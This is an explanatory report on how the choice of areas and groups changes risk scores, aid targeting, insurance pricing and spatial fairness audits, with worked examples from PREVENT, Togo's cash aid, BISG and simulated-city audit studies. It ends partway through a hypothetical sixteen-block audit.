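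Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility*, applied PREVENT to 50,123 patients in Nashville, using the ZIP-code input for nearly all of them. Doctors had generally considered statins, which lower cholesterol, for people with a ten-year risk of at least 7.5%. Among 36,430 patients not yet taking a statin, 9,541 reached that threshold with the older equations and 2,079 with PREVENT, a fall of 78%. Lowering the threshold to 3% would make 27.5% more patients eligible than under the old system. The number of eligible patients would rise by 32.7% among White patients but fall by 4.7% among Black patients.

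Adding the ZIP code lowered average risk estimates only for patients who were not Black, so PREVENT's reduction in risk estimates became more even between the groups. The study does not give an error rate, because the researchers compared eligibility under two formulas and did not follow patients to see who became ill. They changed the equations and the threshold but not the size of the area. To isolate the effect of area size, they could replace the deprivation value for each patient's ZIP code with the value for the patient's tract, keep everything else in PREVENT fixed, and count the patients whose risk estimates cross the threshold.

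### Cash aid in Togo

In 2020 the government of Togo wanted to send emergency cash to poor people but had no register of who they were. It first used a poverty map, made partly from satellite images, to choose the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons (small administrative areas). Within those cantons, a model estimated each mobile subscriber's daily consumption from patterns of calls, texts and other phone use, and the programme paid those whose estimated consumption was below $1.25 a day.

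In a 2022 study, Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues compared this system with other ways of choosing the poorest 29% of people, the share the programme could afford to pay, and checked each against survey data. In the 100 cantons, the phone model missed 53% of the poor (its exclusion error), while the alternatives open to the government at the time, such as paying everyone in the poorest cantons, missed 59% or more. In a hypothetical national programme, the phone model would miss 50% and the alternatives at least 52%. Choosing people at random would miss 71%.

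The phone model made 4% to 21% fewer exclusion errors than the geographic options, but 9% to 35% more than methods that would require a full register of households' circumstances, which Togo did not have. The phone model still missed about half the people it was meant to reach.

The phone model had a larger advantage in the rural test, which covered only the poorest cantons, than in the national test. This fits Shirali, Abebe and Hardt's theoretical result that individual predictions are most useful when areas differ little, since the government had already removed the richer cantons. But the two tests also defined poverty differently. The national test used measured consumption, while the rural test used an estimate based on household characteristics, collected by phone. The rural test therefore excluded people without phones, whom the phone model could not have scored either.

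A government can use Aiken and colleagues' comparison to see which available method misses fewer people, but not why. Moving from cantons to phone subscribers changes the unit, the data and the rule for selecting recipients at once. A researcher could separate the effects of the unit and the data by averaging the phone model's estimates within each canton and ranking cantons by those averages. The data would stay the same, so any increase in exclusion errors would come from treating everyone in a canton alike. The researcher could then measure the effect of the data by ranking cantons by the satellite map instead.

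In Nigeria, Isabella Smythe and Joshua Blumenstock (2022) found that a satellite-based map made by machine learning could direct cash to the poor while wrongly excluding and including fewer people than targeting based on a recent national survey. But the survey had no interviews in most of the country's small wards, so much of the benefit may come from the map's ability to rank smaller places. In 2023, Emily Aiken, Esther Rolf and Blumenstock examined maps of ten countries and found systematic differences in error between urban and rural areas. A ministry that ranked places by predicted wealth could therefore pass over poor towns or villages because the map overestimated their wealth relative to other places.

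### How insurers draw territories

Car insurers usually divide a state into rating territories and charge drivers partly according to the territory where they keep the car. An actuary typically starts with ZIP codes or smaller areas and calculates the average cost of claims per insured car, after adjusting for differences between drivers. Many areas have too few claims for a reliable average, so the actuary blends each one with its surroundings. A traditional formula for the weight on the area's own average is

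Z = √(number of claims / 1,082), up to a maximum of 1

About 1,082 claims are needed to measure claim frequency to within 5%, nine times out of ten. An area with 271 claims has a Z of about 0.5, so its own average cost and the average for its surroundings get about equal weight. If those averages are $900 and $600, the estimate is $750. The actuary then groups areas with similar estimates into territories. Everyone in a territory gets the same location factor, but a driver across the street may be in a different territory and get a different factor.

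US health insurance shows how much boundaries can matter. Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers selling to individuals must charge people of the same age and smoking status the same price for a plan throughout a rating area, and states decide how to group counties into these areas. Michael Dickstein, Mark Duggan and colleagues compared states' choices in a 2015 study. Where states had grouped small rural counties with neighbouring cities, the rural counties had 0.6 to 0.8 more insurers on average, and annual premiums were $200 to $300 lower. The boundaries affected competition as well as how risk was shared. However, states that drew larger areas may have differed in other ways, and rural savings could come at city residents' expense.

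Insurers argue that location carries real risk, since theft, traffic and repair costs vary from place to place. Critics reply that in segregated cities a ZIP code also stands in for race. Both can be right. Suppose two territories have equal numbers of drivers and average claims of $900 and $600, and each driver pays the average for their territory. If 80% of drivers in the first territory and 20% in the second belong to a minority, minority drivers pay $840 on average and everyone else pays $660. Minority drivers therefore pay $180 more on average, even though prices match the average claims in each territory. A careful minority driver in the expensive territory also pays for neighbours' claims.

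A 2017 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica and the magazine *Consumer Reports* tested whether premiums differed even where risk did not. It compared ZIP codes with similar insurance payouts in four states and found that some insurers charged about 30% more on average in mostly minority areas. The insurance industry objected that the payouts were averages over all companies, whereas each insurer sets prices from its own claims. Each insurer's claims by ZIP code could settle that objection, but insurers rarely publish them.

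Removing location from the formula would also remove any relevant information it carries besides race. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, accept that a stand-in for race can contain such information, but they still argue for legal protection against discrimination by ZIP code because many poor families cannot move even when they want to. In Illinois, a bill to ban the use of ZIP codes in insurance quotes failed after the ProPublica investigation, and another legislator proposed a similar ban in 2023.

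For credit, there is better evidence from comparing the two sides of a boundary. In the 1930s a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, graded city neighbourhoods by lending risk and marked the worst grade in red. Daniel Aaronson, Daniel Hartley and Bhashkar Mazumder (2021) compared areas close to these boundaries over the following decades. They concluded that a lower grade reduced home ownership, house values and rents and increased segregation. The agency had often drawn its lines where neighbourhoods already differed, so the researchers also compared these boundaries with similar places where it had drawn no line. Other researchers, including Price Fishback, doubt that lenders made much use of the maps and think that the grades mostly recorded existing disadvantage.

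### Inferring race from surname and address

To check whether a lender or insurer treats racial groups differently, an auditor needs to know people's race, which companies often do not record. A common substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with the population of their neighbourhood:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

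The symbol ∝ means the results must be scaled to add up to 1. The first factor comes from a national list of surnames, and the second is the share of each group's national population that lives in the area. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to address.

Suppose a country has 40 million Black and 200 million White residents, and half the people with a certain surname are Black. If someone with that surname lives in a ZIP code with 5,000 Black and 25,000 White residents, the estimated probability that the person is Black stays at 50%, because the ZIP code has the same ratio as the country. If the auditor instead uses the person's block group, which has 800 Black and 200 White residents, the estimate rises to 95%. For someone with the same surname in another block group of that ZIP code, with 100 Black and 1,900 White residents, it would be 21%.

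An audit then counts each person partly towards each group, in proportion to these probabilities. The choice of area can change the result even when the company's decisions stay the same. Suppose a ZIP code consists of two block groups with 1,000 loan applicants each. The first has 800 Black and 200 White applicants, and the second has the reverse. The table compares three possible lenders and ignores surnames to keep the arithmetic simple. Gaps are the Black refusal rate minus the White refusal rate, in percentage points.

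| Refused in first block group | Refused in second | True gap | Gap using block groups | Gap using ZIP code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of everyone | 10% of everyone | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 26% of Black, 14% of White | 26% of Black, 14% of White | 12 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 27.5% of Black, 40% of White | 2% of Black, 12% of White | 4.8 | 12 | 0 |

Using the ZIP code hides the gap for all three lenders, because every applicant gets the same 50% probability. Using block groups gives the right answer for the first lender, whose refusals depend only on location, but understates the gap for the second and exaggerates it for the third. Adding surnames would improve the estimates, but they would still misstate the gap if people whose race the method gets wrong also have different outcomes.

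*De-Biasing the Bias* derives a formula for this bias in measures such as the false negative rate. Suppose a group makes up 12% of the patients whom a health score misses, but those patients' inferred probabilities of belonging to the group average 10%. The group's estimated false negative rate will be a sixth too low, even if its share of all patients with the disease is estimated correctly. The paper recommends repeating the calculation for a range of plausible errors, because an auditor without recorded race cannot observe the true 12% share.

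Some voter files record race, so researchers can test the method on them. Jesse Clark, John Curiel and Tyler Steelman (2022) used Georgia's voter file to compare areas of different sizes. ZIP codes were an acceptable alternative to census blocks for identifying Black and White voters, but blocks were the most accurate for Asian and Hispanic voters. The test did not measure errors in estimated disparities, which also depend on how the lender makes decisions, as the table above shows.

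An audit may mix several units. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, explained in 2014 that it used block groups for addresses it could locate precisely and larger areas for others. If hard-to-locate addresses are more common in the countryside, estimates of rural borrowers' race will tend to be cruder. A difference between urban and rural lending gaps could then come from the lenders or from the areas the auditor used.

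## Simulated tests of spatial fairness audits

Suppose a lender refuses 40% of applicants in one district and 20% in the next. An auditor who measures that gap still can't tell whether the lender treated anyone unfairly, because applicants in the first district may have had lower incomes or larger debts. Real data don't record which decisions were unfair, so researchers can't count how many an audit finds or how often it wrongly flags a fair lender. They therefore create artificial data in which they choose who is treated unfairly, run the audit without giving it that information, and compare the results with their choices.

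### Scanning a map for unusual places

*Auditing for Spatial Fairness* (Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) defines an algorithm as spatially fair if its outcomes are independent of location. This means people inside any region have the same chance of a positive outcome, such as a loan, as people outside it. An auditor can check errors the same way by looking only at people who should have had a positive outcome.

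Observed rates always differ a little by chance. To allow for this, the researchers adapted the spatial scan statistic, which Martin Kulldorff published in 1997 and which has its roots in the search for disease clusters. The method has five steps:

1. Choose many candidate regions of different sizes and positions. They may overlap.
2. For each region, calculate how much better the data fit two separate rates, one inside and one outside, than a single rate for everyone.
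3. Keep the largest of these ratios.
4. Generate many artificial datasets in which location has no effect, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on each.
5. Rank the real ratio among the artificial ones. If it comes k-th out of w, the p-value is k/w, and a small p-value is evidence of unfairness.

(One sentence in the paper reverses the last rule, but its examples apply the rule correctly.)

Let N be the number of people and P the number with a positive outcome, and let n and p be the same counts inside a region. The likelihood of the data under a single rate is

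L₀ = (P/N)^P × (1 − P/N)^(N − P)

With separate rates, and q = (P − p) / (N − n) for the rate outside, it is

L₁ = (p/n)^p × (1 − p/n)^(n − p) × q^(P − p) × (1 − q)^(N − n − P + p)

The ratio L₁ / L₀ is 1 when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart.

Lettich and colleagues illustrate the choice of regions with a map of 52 people, 24 with a positive outcome and 28 with a negative one. The map contains a hotspot, an area of unusual treatment, where only 10% of outcomes are positive. They do not say how many people are in the hotspot. The smallest group that fits the rate exactly is ten people with one positive outcome, but 20 people with two would also fit.

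If the hotspot has ten people, the positive rate is 1/10 inside and 23/42 outside. The natural logarithms of L₀ and L₁ are −35.89 and −32.17, so the ratio L₁/L₀ is e^3.72, or about 41. The table compares this result with those for a hotspot of 20 people and for half of the map. Lettich and colleagues put the positive rate in that half at about 43%, which would match 12 of 28 people. The last column gives the chance of a ratio at least that large if someone shuffled the 52 outcomes at random and looked only at that region.

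| Region | People | Positive outcomes | L₁ / L₀ | Chance under shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspot, if it has 10 people | 10 | 1 | 41 | 1.4% |
| Hotspot, if it has 20 people | 20 | 2 | 13,500 | 0.004% |
| Half of the map | 28 | 12 | 1.1 | 78% |

The missing head count matters because a hotspot of ten people would not reach the 1% significance level that Lettich and colleagues use in their experiments, even if the auditor had tested no other region. Testing many regions, like testing many social groups, produces more false alarms. Step 4 corrects for the number of regions tested by also taking the largest ratio from each artificial dataset.

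As in the four-block town, badly placed boundaries can hide the disparity. Dividing the map into four strips in one direction isolates the hotspot much better than dividing it in half, but four strips in the other direction hide it again. Auditors therefore take candidate areas from many grids with different cell sizes and positions.

### A fair Florida and a real bank

Sacharidis and colleagues tested their method on two artificial datasets, each with 10,000 outcomes, half of them positive. In one, every outcome had a 50% chance of being positive, and the locations came from real loan applications in Florida. In the other, the locations were spread evenly over a rectangle, and the left half had twice as many positive outcomes as the right. The method correctly classified the first dataset as fair and the second as unfair.

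Xie and colleagues' method, which averages the variance over many grids, wrongly rated the fair data as less fair than the unfair data, with scores of 0.0522 and 0.0431. The real gap between left and right accounts for about 0.028 of the unfair data's score. The fair data's score came entirely from noise, because many cells in the Florida data contain only a few people, whose outcomes can be mostly positive or mostly negative by chance.

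Two datasets show that a method can give the right answer, but not how often it does. Lettich and colleagues similarly criticize the study for not measuring how reliably the scan detects or locates unfairness.

Sacharidis and colleagues also scanned 206,418 mortgage applications made to Bank of America in 2021, 62% of which the bank had approved. On a grid of 5,000 cells, the test flagged 59, including part of northern California where the bank had approved 84% of almost 8,000 applications. The variance measure instead highlighted places such as a cell in Iowa with five applications, all refused. At the national refusal rate, five random applications would all be refused about 0.8% of the time, so a map with thousands of cells could easily contain such a place by chance.

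In an audit of errors, the researchers trained a model to recognise serious crimes in Los Angeles police data. The model identified 58% of the serious crimes across the city, but 51% of the nearly 3,000 in one Hollywood cell.

None of these results proves that the bank or the model was unfair. Applicants in northern California may have had higher incomes, and Sacharidis and colleagues leave it to the auditor to find out whether a difference is justified. Even a small difference can be statistically significant. In a cell with 8,000 applications, a gap of just over two percentage points would have been enough. Lettich and colleagues treat the acceptable size of a gap as a separate decision. With a tolerance of five points, approval rates of 60% and 56% would pass, but 60% and 52% would not.

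### Forty grids over Atlanta

Lettich and colleagues ran a much larger test, using a version of the scan for people who regularly spend time in several places. They simulated ten days of trips to work, shops and restaurants by 100,000 artificial people in an area of Atlanta about 4.7 by 4.8 kilometres. They laid 40 grids over the area, with eight cell sizes from 50 to 1,000 metres and five positions for each size. On every grid, they linked each person to the cells where that person had stopped on the most days, up to a maximum of eight. The scan then tested every combination that could be formed from a single person's cells.

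To plant unfairness, the researchers took the outlines of random census block groups and rotated, moved and resized them, so that the hotspots would not line up with any grid. People who had stopped in all the regions of a hotspot then got a different chance of a positive outcome from everyone else. In the standard setting, a hotspot had two regions and about 400 people, and the gap was 40 percentage points. The researchers created 1,000 datasets for each setting and measured three things:

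- power, the share of datasets in which the scan detected unfairness
- sensitivity, the share of affected people whom it flagged
- precision, the share of flagged people who were affected

Sensitivity and precision cover only the datasets where the scan detected something. The table shows results pooled from all 40 grids. The last column is a rough estimate from the averages.

| People in hotspot | Power | Sensitivity | Precision | People flagged |
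|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.904 | 0.773 | 0.384 | 400 |
| 300 | 0.986 | 0.866 | 0.262 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 0.998 | 0.926 | 0.193 | 1,900 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.162 | 3,000 |
| 600 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.135 | 4,300 |

The scan almost always detected the larger hotspots, but it also flagged many unaffected people. With 600 people in the hotspot, it found about 585 of them and flagged roughly 3,700 others. Lettich and colleagues think this happens because larger hotspots have longer boundaries, so more of the flagged cells include unaffected people nearby. The result still narrows the search, since 13.5% of the people flagged were affected, compared with 0.6% of the whole population.

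Pooling gave the highest power and sensitivity but lowered precision. Among single grids, coarse ones generally detected unfairness better, and fine ones located it better. The best cell width for detection ranged from 400 to 800 metres depending on the size of the hotspot, which an auditor would not know in advance.

The researchers therefore suggest pooling all the grids to decide whether there is a problem, then using coarse grids to find the general area and fine ones to narrow it down. They tried this on one randomly chosen dataset without looking at where the hotspots were. The search produced three areas that roughly covered the four regions of the two hotspots. This single test doesn't show how often the method would succeed, and someone still has to judge when a finer map has improved the answer.

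Using 40 grids also creates more chances for a false alarm, so Lettich and colleagues take the largest ratio across all the grids, both in the real data and in each of 999 shuffled copies.

Every dataset in the experiment contained planted unfairness, so the results do not include a false alarm rate. Shuffling keeps that rate at 1% only if a fair model would give people in every place the same chance of a positive outcome. If jobs and incomes differ between districts, a fair lender's decisions will differ too, and the scan may flag them as unfair.

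### Six steps for an audit

Similar outcomes often cluster on a map, a tendency that statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Majumdar, Flynn and Mitra (2022), in *Detecting Bias in the Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation*, argued that this clustering can distort tests for bias and proposed measuring it and accounting for it. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, go further and ask a regulator to decide in advance how much clustering a fair system may show. Their protocol has six steps:

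1. The regulator declares which features make two people comparable, such as income, and how to treat the influence of location on those features.
2. The regulator declares how much spatial variation in outcomes is legitimate.
3. The auditor maps the protected group's share of the population and the effect of location on the features, without using the outcomes.
4. The auditor calculates the disparity between comparable people, with its uncertainty.
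5. The auditor compares the result with what a fair system would produce in the same population.
6. The auditor reports the verdict together with the declarations from steps 1 and 2.

The protected group is one that discrimination law covers, such as a racial minority. The disparity measure comes from the team's earlier paper, *B-Fair* (2026). It links people with similar qualifications into pairs and counts a pair against the system if the person from the area with the larger protected share got the worse outcome. The score is

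T = Σ wᵢⱼ × |πᵢ − πⱼ| × Δᵢⱼ ÷ Σ wᵢⱼ

Here πᵢ is the protected group's share where person i lives, and wᵢⱼ is larger for people with more similar qualifications. Δᵢⱼ is 1 if the pair counts against the system and 0 otherwise.

A fair system scores above zero. Suppose a lender in one city refuses everyone with a probability of 50%, and the two people in every pair live in areas where the protected share is 60% and 20%. The lender will refuse the first person and approve the second by chance in a quarter of pairs, so the average score is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. In a second city, where the shares are 45% and 35%, a lender with the same refusal rate would average 0.025. A regulator who set a national limit of 0.05 would usually fail the first lender, although both are fair. But a lender in the second city that refused 65% of people in areas with the higher protected share and 40% elsewhere would pass,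 with a score of only about 0.039.

Step 1 relies on a strong assumption about location. Jafta and colleagues subtract the part of each feature that location explains, because they do not want a neighbourhood's advantages to count as personal merit. Someone who earns $40,000 where the average is $30,000 therefore counts as better qualified than someone who earns $50,000 where the average is $60,000. A lender concerned with ability to repay might reasonably rank them the other way round. Under the protocol, a regulator can choose to treat location differently but must declare this before the audit.

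### Declaring a legitimate scale

For step 2, Jafta and colleagues represent legitimate variation as a smooth surface made of bumps centred on an r × r lattice of points. In a city 20 kilometres wide, the points are 20 kilometres apart when r = 2, so the surface can follow only broad trends. The points are 10 kilometres apart when r = 3 and five when r = 5, so the surface can follow smaller local differences.

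The auditor fits a model to the real outcomes, assuming that the chance of a bad outcome depends only on people's qualifications and this surface. The auditor then uses the model to generate 499 new sets of outcomes for the same residents and scores each set in the same way as the real outcomes. The audit flags the system if at most 5% of the 500 scores, including the real one, are at least as high as the real score.

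The tests of the protocol used simulated cities with 800 residents each, about 35% of them in the protected group. In the unfair cities, the odds of a bad outcome rose with the protected group's share of residents in a person's area. For example, if someone had a 50% risk in an area where the group's share was 20%, an equally qualified person had a risk of about 62% where it was 60%. In most tests, outcomes also clustered for reasons unrelated to the protected group.

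Audits that received the true qualifications and the true map of the protected group, but not the surface, flagged 15.9% of the fair cities because they treated any chance overlap between legitimate clustering and the group's neighbourhoods as discrimination. An audit that also received the true legitimate pattern flagged 5.3%. The next table gives the results for different surfaces. For the last column, the researchers adjusted every test to flag exactly 5% of fair cities.

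| r | Fair cities flagged | Unfair cities flagged | Unfair cities flagged, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4% | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 46.6% | 48.0% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 14.6% | 26.8% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 11.0% | 24.6% |

The apparent advantage of r = 2 disappears after the adjustment. Finer surfaces really do miss more unfairness, because they can follow the boundaries of segregated neighbourhoods, so the audit treats the resulting disparity as legitimate.

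The value of r has much the same role as cell size, although the method does not divide the city into cells. Raising r from 3 to 5 cuts the detection rate by more than two-thirds, even though no lender's decisions change. Someone who could choose r after seeing the outcomes could therefore often determine the audit's result. To prevent this, Jafta and colleagues want regulators to record the choice in advance, as medical researchers register a trial. They also want auditors to report results for slightly coarser and finer surfaces.

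### Borrowed thresholds

The researchers then tested what happens if a regulator sets one threshold for every city. They set the threshold at a score that only 5% of fair cities without clustering exceeded, and applied it to cities with clustering. They compared this with calibrating each audit on its own city, using r = 3.

| What the auditor knows | Threshold | Fair cities flagged | Unfair cities flagged |
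|---|---|---|---|
| True map and qualifications | Borrowed | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| True map and qualifications | Calibrated | 6.2% | 43.8% |
| Estimates only | Borrowed | 9.2% | 27.4% |
| Estimates only | Calibrated | 3.4% | 22.4% |

A real auditor would have only estimates, as in the last two rows. There, calibration reduced false alarms from 9.2% to 3.4% and detection from 27.4% to 22.4%. An auditor with perfect information would see a larger fall in false alarms, from 21.0% to 6.2%, but would also lose far more detections.

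The borrowed threshold failed because clustering changed how much the scores of fair cities differed from each other. Their average score rose only from 0.0424 to 0.0439, but the share of total variance due to differences between cities rose from 8% to 67%, because legitimate clusters happened to overlap with the protected group's neighbourhoods in some cities but not others.

Jafta and colleagues picked two of the simulated cities to illustrate the problem. The first was fair but scored 0.0468, above the borrowed threshold of 0.0441. The calibrated audit did not flag it, because a fair system there would average 0.0455. The second was unfair but scored 0.0405, below the borrowed threshold. The calibrated audit flagged it, because a fair system there would average 0.0363 and exceed 0.0396 only 5% of the time. With a finer surface, the second city might have passed.

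### How much a verdict is worth

The calibrated audit missed 78% of the unfair cities, and Jafta and colleagues accept that passing it is weak evidence of fairness. If half of all systems were unfair in the way the researchers simulated, a system that passed would still have a 45% chance of being unfair, down from 50% before the audit.

A flag is more informative than a pass. Under the same assumption, 87% of the systems that the calibrated audit flags are unfair, compared with 75% for the borrowed threshold. If only 10% of systems are unfair, these figures fall to 42% and 25%. A regulator could therefore use a flag as a reason to investigate, but should not take a pass as proof that a system is fair.

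The detection rate is low partly because the auditor has to estimate where the protected group lives. With only 800 residents, the estimated map is too smooth, so it understates the differences between areas and lowers the disparity score by about a fifth. An auditor who knew the true map and the true qualifications would detect 43.8% of unfair cities instead of 22.4%.

Allowing for legitimate patterns also makes audits miss more unfair systems, even where no such patterns exist. In cities without clustering, an audit with perfect information and r = 3 detected 47.8% of the unfair systems. If the auditor had known there was no clustering to allow for, the audit could have detected 78.6%.

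The scan in Lettich and colleagues' study detected at least 90% of the hotspots in the table above, but that doesn't show that it's a better method. Detection was easier because the simulation had 100,000 people, a gap of 40 percentage points and no legitimate clustering that could be mistaken for a hotspot. Nobody has run both methods on the same simulated cities.

More data might help the realistic audit, but Jafta and colleagues ran it only with 800 residents. In audits with perfect information and r = 3, the share of fair cities flagged rose from 5.0% with 400 residents to 10.2% with 1,600. This happened because the smooth surface only approximates the true legitimate pattern, and a larger sample makes the mismatch easier to detect. A surface that is adequate for a small audit may therefore be too coarse for a large one.

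Larger samples did not fix the borrowed threshold either. It wrongly flagged 25.0% of fair cities with 400 residents and 17.8% with 1,600. Sampling more people gives a more accurate measurement of each city but does not reduce the differences between cities.

### May a fair system show a pattern?

Sacharidis and colleagues define a fair system as one with no spatial pattern beyond chance, and an auditor who finds a pattern must then look for a justification. Jafta and colleagues object that a test based on this definition mainly measures how strongly outcomes cluster. An insurer that charges more for flood cover beside a river than in a desert produces a strong pattern for a good reason.

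Allowing every spatial pattern would be no better, because segregation is a spatial pattern too. A sufficiently flexible model of a fair world could therefore count any discrimination that follows segregation as fair. Jafta and colleagues contrast flood insurance with lowering someone's credit score because they live in a poor neighbourhood, which they consider illegitimate.

Many cases lie between these two. Saxena and colleagues give local crime rates as an example of information that could legitimately affect a mortgage decision. They also stress that location is not neutral, because segregation and past discrimination influenced where people live and what their neighbourhoods are like. A lender could argue that crime lowers the value of the property securing the loan, and a critic could reply that decades of refused loans helped to cause the crime. Both could be right and still disagree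 about whether today's lender should take crime rates into account, and loan records could not settle that disagreement.

In 2025, Nripsuta Saxena, Ronit Mathur and Cyrus Shahabi published a method designed to avoid having to declare a legitimate scale. It compares outcomes between pairs of cells whose residents are similar in relevant features but differ in a protected one, such as race. *B-Fair* credits this method with helping to separate outcomes that depend on location from those that affect protected groups. Lettich and colleagues object that an auditor must still decide what counts as similar. They add that someone could hide unfairness by redrawing the cells to merge an affected area with its neighbours.

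Some of the disagreement arises because the audits measure different things. Suppose a lender refuses qualified people in a poor mining town where hardly anyone belongs to a protected group. A scan could flag the town, but Jafta and colleagues' score would largely miss it, because the refusals are not concentrated where the protected group lives. Suppose instead that the protected group makes up the same share of every neighbourhood in a city, and a lender refuses everyone in that group. The differences in share between neighbourhoods, πᵢ − πⱼ, are all zero, so the score is zero. A scan would probably find nothing either, because the refusals would be spread evenly across the map. To detect this discrimination, an auditor would have to compare people by race.

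### What artificial cities leave out

In both sets of experiments, the researchers planted the kind of unfairness that their method was designed to find. Lettich and colleagues changed the outcomes of people who shared a set of places, which are the groups their scan searches for. In the unfair cities that Jafta and colleagues tested, an area's disadvantage rose steadily with the share of its population in the protected group. A real lender might instead discriminate only on certain streets or only against applicants with low incomes, and the detection rates might be quite different.

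Legitimate clustering may also be harder to separate from discrimination in real cities than in the artificial ones. Jafta and colleagues generated the two patterns independently, so they overlapped only by chance. Where past discrimination has pushed a minority into districts with fewer jobs, the patterns will overlap systematically. The surface might then absorb more of the real unfairness or miss some of the legitimate differences, and the published error rates would not apply.

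The simulations were numerous but had much in common. Lettich and colleagues generated thousands of datasets, but all used the same ten days of movement by the same artificial people in one part of Atlanta. Jafta and colleagues generated a new city each time, but always placed residents at random on a square, without rivers, parks or dense centres. All the grids in the Atlanta experiment had square cells, so its results do not show how well a scan would work with census tracts or postal areas.

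Researchers could make the tests more realistic by planting known errors in real records. For example, they could reverse some loan approvals in chosen neighbourhoods and count how many of the reversals an audit detects. This would preserve the real geography, including any link between segregation and income. But the original decisions might already contain discrimination, so if an audit flagged a neighbourhood whose records the researchers had not changed, they could not tell whether the flag was a false alarm.

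## How to test a risk score for sensitivity to its units

An auditor of a real risk score usually doesn't know which decisions based on it were unfair, but can still measure how much the decisions depend on the units. The auditor changes the units, keeps everything else the same and counts the people whose treatment changes. Saxena and colleagues recommend checking fairness over several plausible boundaries and unit sizes, and publishing how the results vary. They don't specify which boundaries to try or what to count.

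### Planning the test

The evaluator should first write down the decision and whom it affects, for example "the state reserves money for tracts in the top quarter". Writing "the model scores tracts" is not enough, because it describes a calculation rather than a decision that people can gain or lose from. The evaluator then records the unit that designers chose for the inputs, labels, training objective, decision and evaluation. This record often reveals a mismatch, such as a programme that pays households but counts its successes by district.

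Next comes a list of alternative units, which the evaluator fixes before calculating any results. A reasonable list includes:

- other official levels, such as block groups and ZIP codes
- grids of several cell sizes, each in several positions
- random regroupings of small areas into districts about as large as the official ones
- coarse and granular social groups, and their combinations with sex or age

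Each map should be one the agency could have adopted and defended in public. The plan also has to fix the rule for designating districts. If a programme helps the top quarter of districts, it may reach far more or fewer people under a map with districts of unequal size, so the evaluator may need to hold constant the number of residents helped rather than the share of districts.

### Drawing random maps

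Openshaw and Taylor drew their random maps of Iowa by growing districts from random starting points. Districts drawn that way can differ greatly in population, which mixes scale effects with zoning effects. Daryl DeFord, Moon Duchin and Justin Solomon described a better method in 2019 for studying electoral districts. They called it recombination:

1. Link every small area to the areas that border it.
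2. Pick two neighbouring districts at random and merge them.
3. Inside the merged district, draw a random tree, which is a set of links that joins all the areas without forming a loop.
4. Find a link whose removal would leave two parts with nearly equal populations. If there is none, draw another tree.
5. Remove that link, so that the two parts become new districts, and return to step 2.

Removing one link from a tree always leaves two connected pieces, so neither new district is split into separate parts. Suppose a town is a square of 16 blocks, divided into quarters, and the program merges the two western quarters. The tree connecting their eight blocks has seven links. If it runs down each of the two columns and crosses between them once, cutting the crossing link replaces the two square districts with two long ones.

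The method is more likely to produce maps with compact districts, because more trees fit inside such districts. Consecutive maps also resemble each other, since each round changes only two districts. An evaluator should therefore keep only maps that are many rounds apart, and check that different starting maps lead to similar results.

### Three separate tests

Rescoring applies the trained model to new units without retraining it. It estimates how the scores would change if a council redrew its districts but kept its formula.

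Retraining builds the model again from data on the new units, which can change the formula as well as the scores. Training is often partly random, so the evaluator should first retrain several times on the official units and count how many designations change from chance alone.

Re-auditing tests whether a published finding of fairness depends on the auditor's categories. It regroups the people and compares error rates again, without changing any decision about who gets help.

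An evaluator who changes the units, the model and the comparison groups at once can't tell which of them caused a difference. The results of the three tests should therefore appear separately, with five figures:

- **Flip rate.** This is Σ nᵢ × cᵢ ÷ Σ nᵢ, where nᵢ is the population of small area i, and cᵢ is 1 if its designation changes and 0 if not. Counting people matters. If nine villages of 100 people change status and a town of 9,100 does not, 90% of places flip but only 9% of people.
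- **Range of ranks.** Maps can have different numbers of districts, so a comparable rank is the share of residents who live in a higher-scoring district.
- **Range of error gaps.** This is the smallest and largest difference in error rates between the same two groups.
- **The worst-off group.** Its error rate needs an interval, because a small group can look worst by chance.
- **People whose designation depends on the map.** These are residents who qualify on some of the listed maps but not on others.

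### An audit of sixteen blocks

A hypothetical town has 16 blocks of 100 residents each. A survey of every household has found who needs help, but in future years the council will have only electricity billing records. In each cell below, the first number is how many residents are behind on their bills and the second is how many need help. Row 1 is farthest north and column A is farthest west.

| | A | B | C | D |
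|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 / 30 | 32 / 60 | 14 / 20 | 8 / 10 |
| 2 | 28 / 40 | 42 / 70 | 26 / 20 | 12 / 10 |
| 3 | 16 / 20 | 30 / 60 | 22 / 40 | 8 / 20 |
| 4 | 18 / 10 | 16 / 30 | 18 / 20 | 12 / 20 |

The official districts are the four quarters of the town. In the north-west, north-east, south-west and south-east respectively, 30%, 15%, 20% and 15% of residents are behind on bills, and 50%, 15%, 30% and 25% need help. The straight line that best fits these four points is

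score = 2 × (percentage behind on bills) − 10

The council helps everyone in a district that scores at least 40. Only the north-west qualifies, with a score of 50. Of its 400 residents, 200 need help, so the programme misses 280 of the 480 people in need across the town.

The inputs, labels and decision all use the district, and the training objective counts each district once. The evaluation counts people. The evaluator lists six other maps: four rows, four columns, single blocks, the official squares shifted one block east (which leaves half-squares at the edges), and two irregular maps of the kind that recombination produces. A real audit would draw hundreds. The districts of the irregular maps are:

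- Irregular 1: A1, B1, C1, A2; D1, C2, D2, D3; B2, A3, B3, A4; C3, B4, C4, D4
- Irregular 2: A1, A2, A3, A4; B1, C1, D1, B2; C2, D2, C3, D3; B3, B4, C4, D4

The list also includes social groups. Among the people in need, 60 are Korean (15 in A1, 30 in B1 and 15 in B3), 60 are Indian (5 in B2, 25 in B3 and 30 in C3), and the other 360 are White. The table shows the results of rescoring the town with the official formula. The gap in the last column is the false negative rate for Asian residents minus the rate for White residents, in percentage points.

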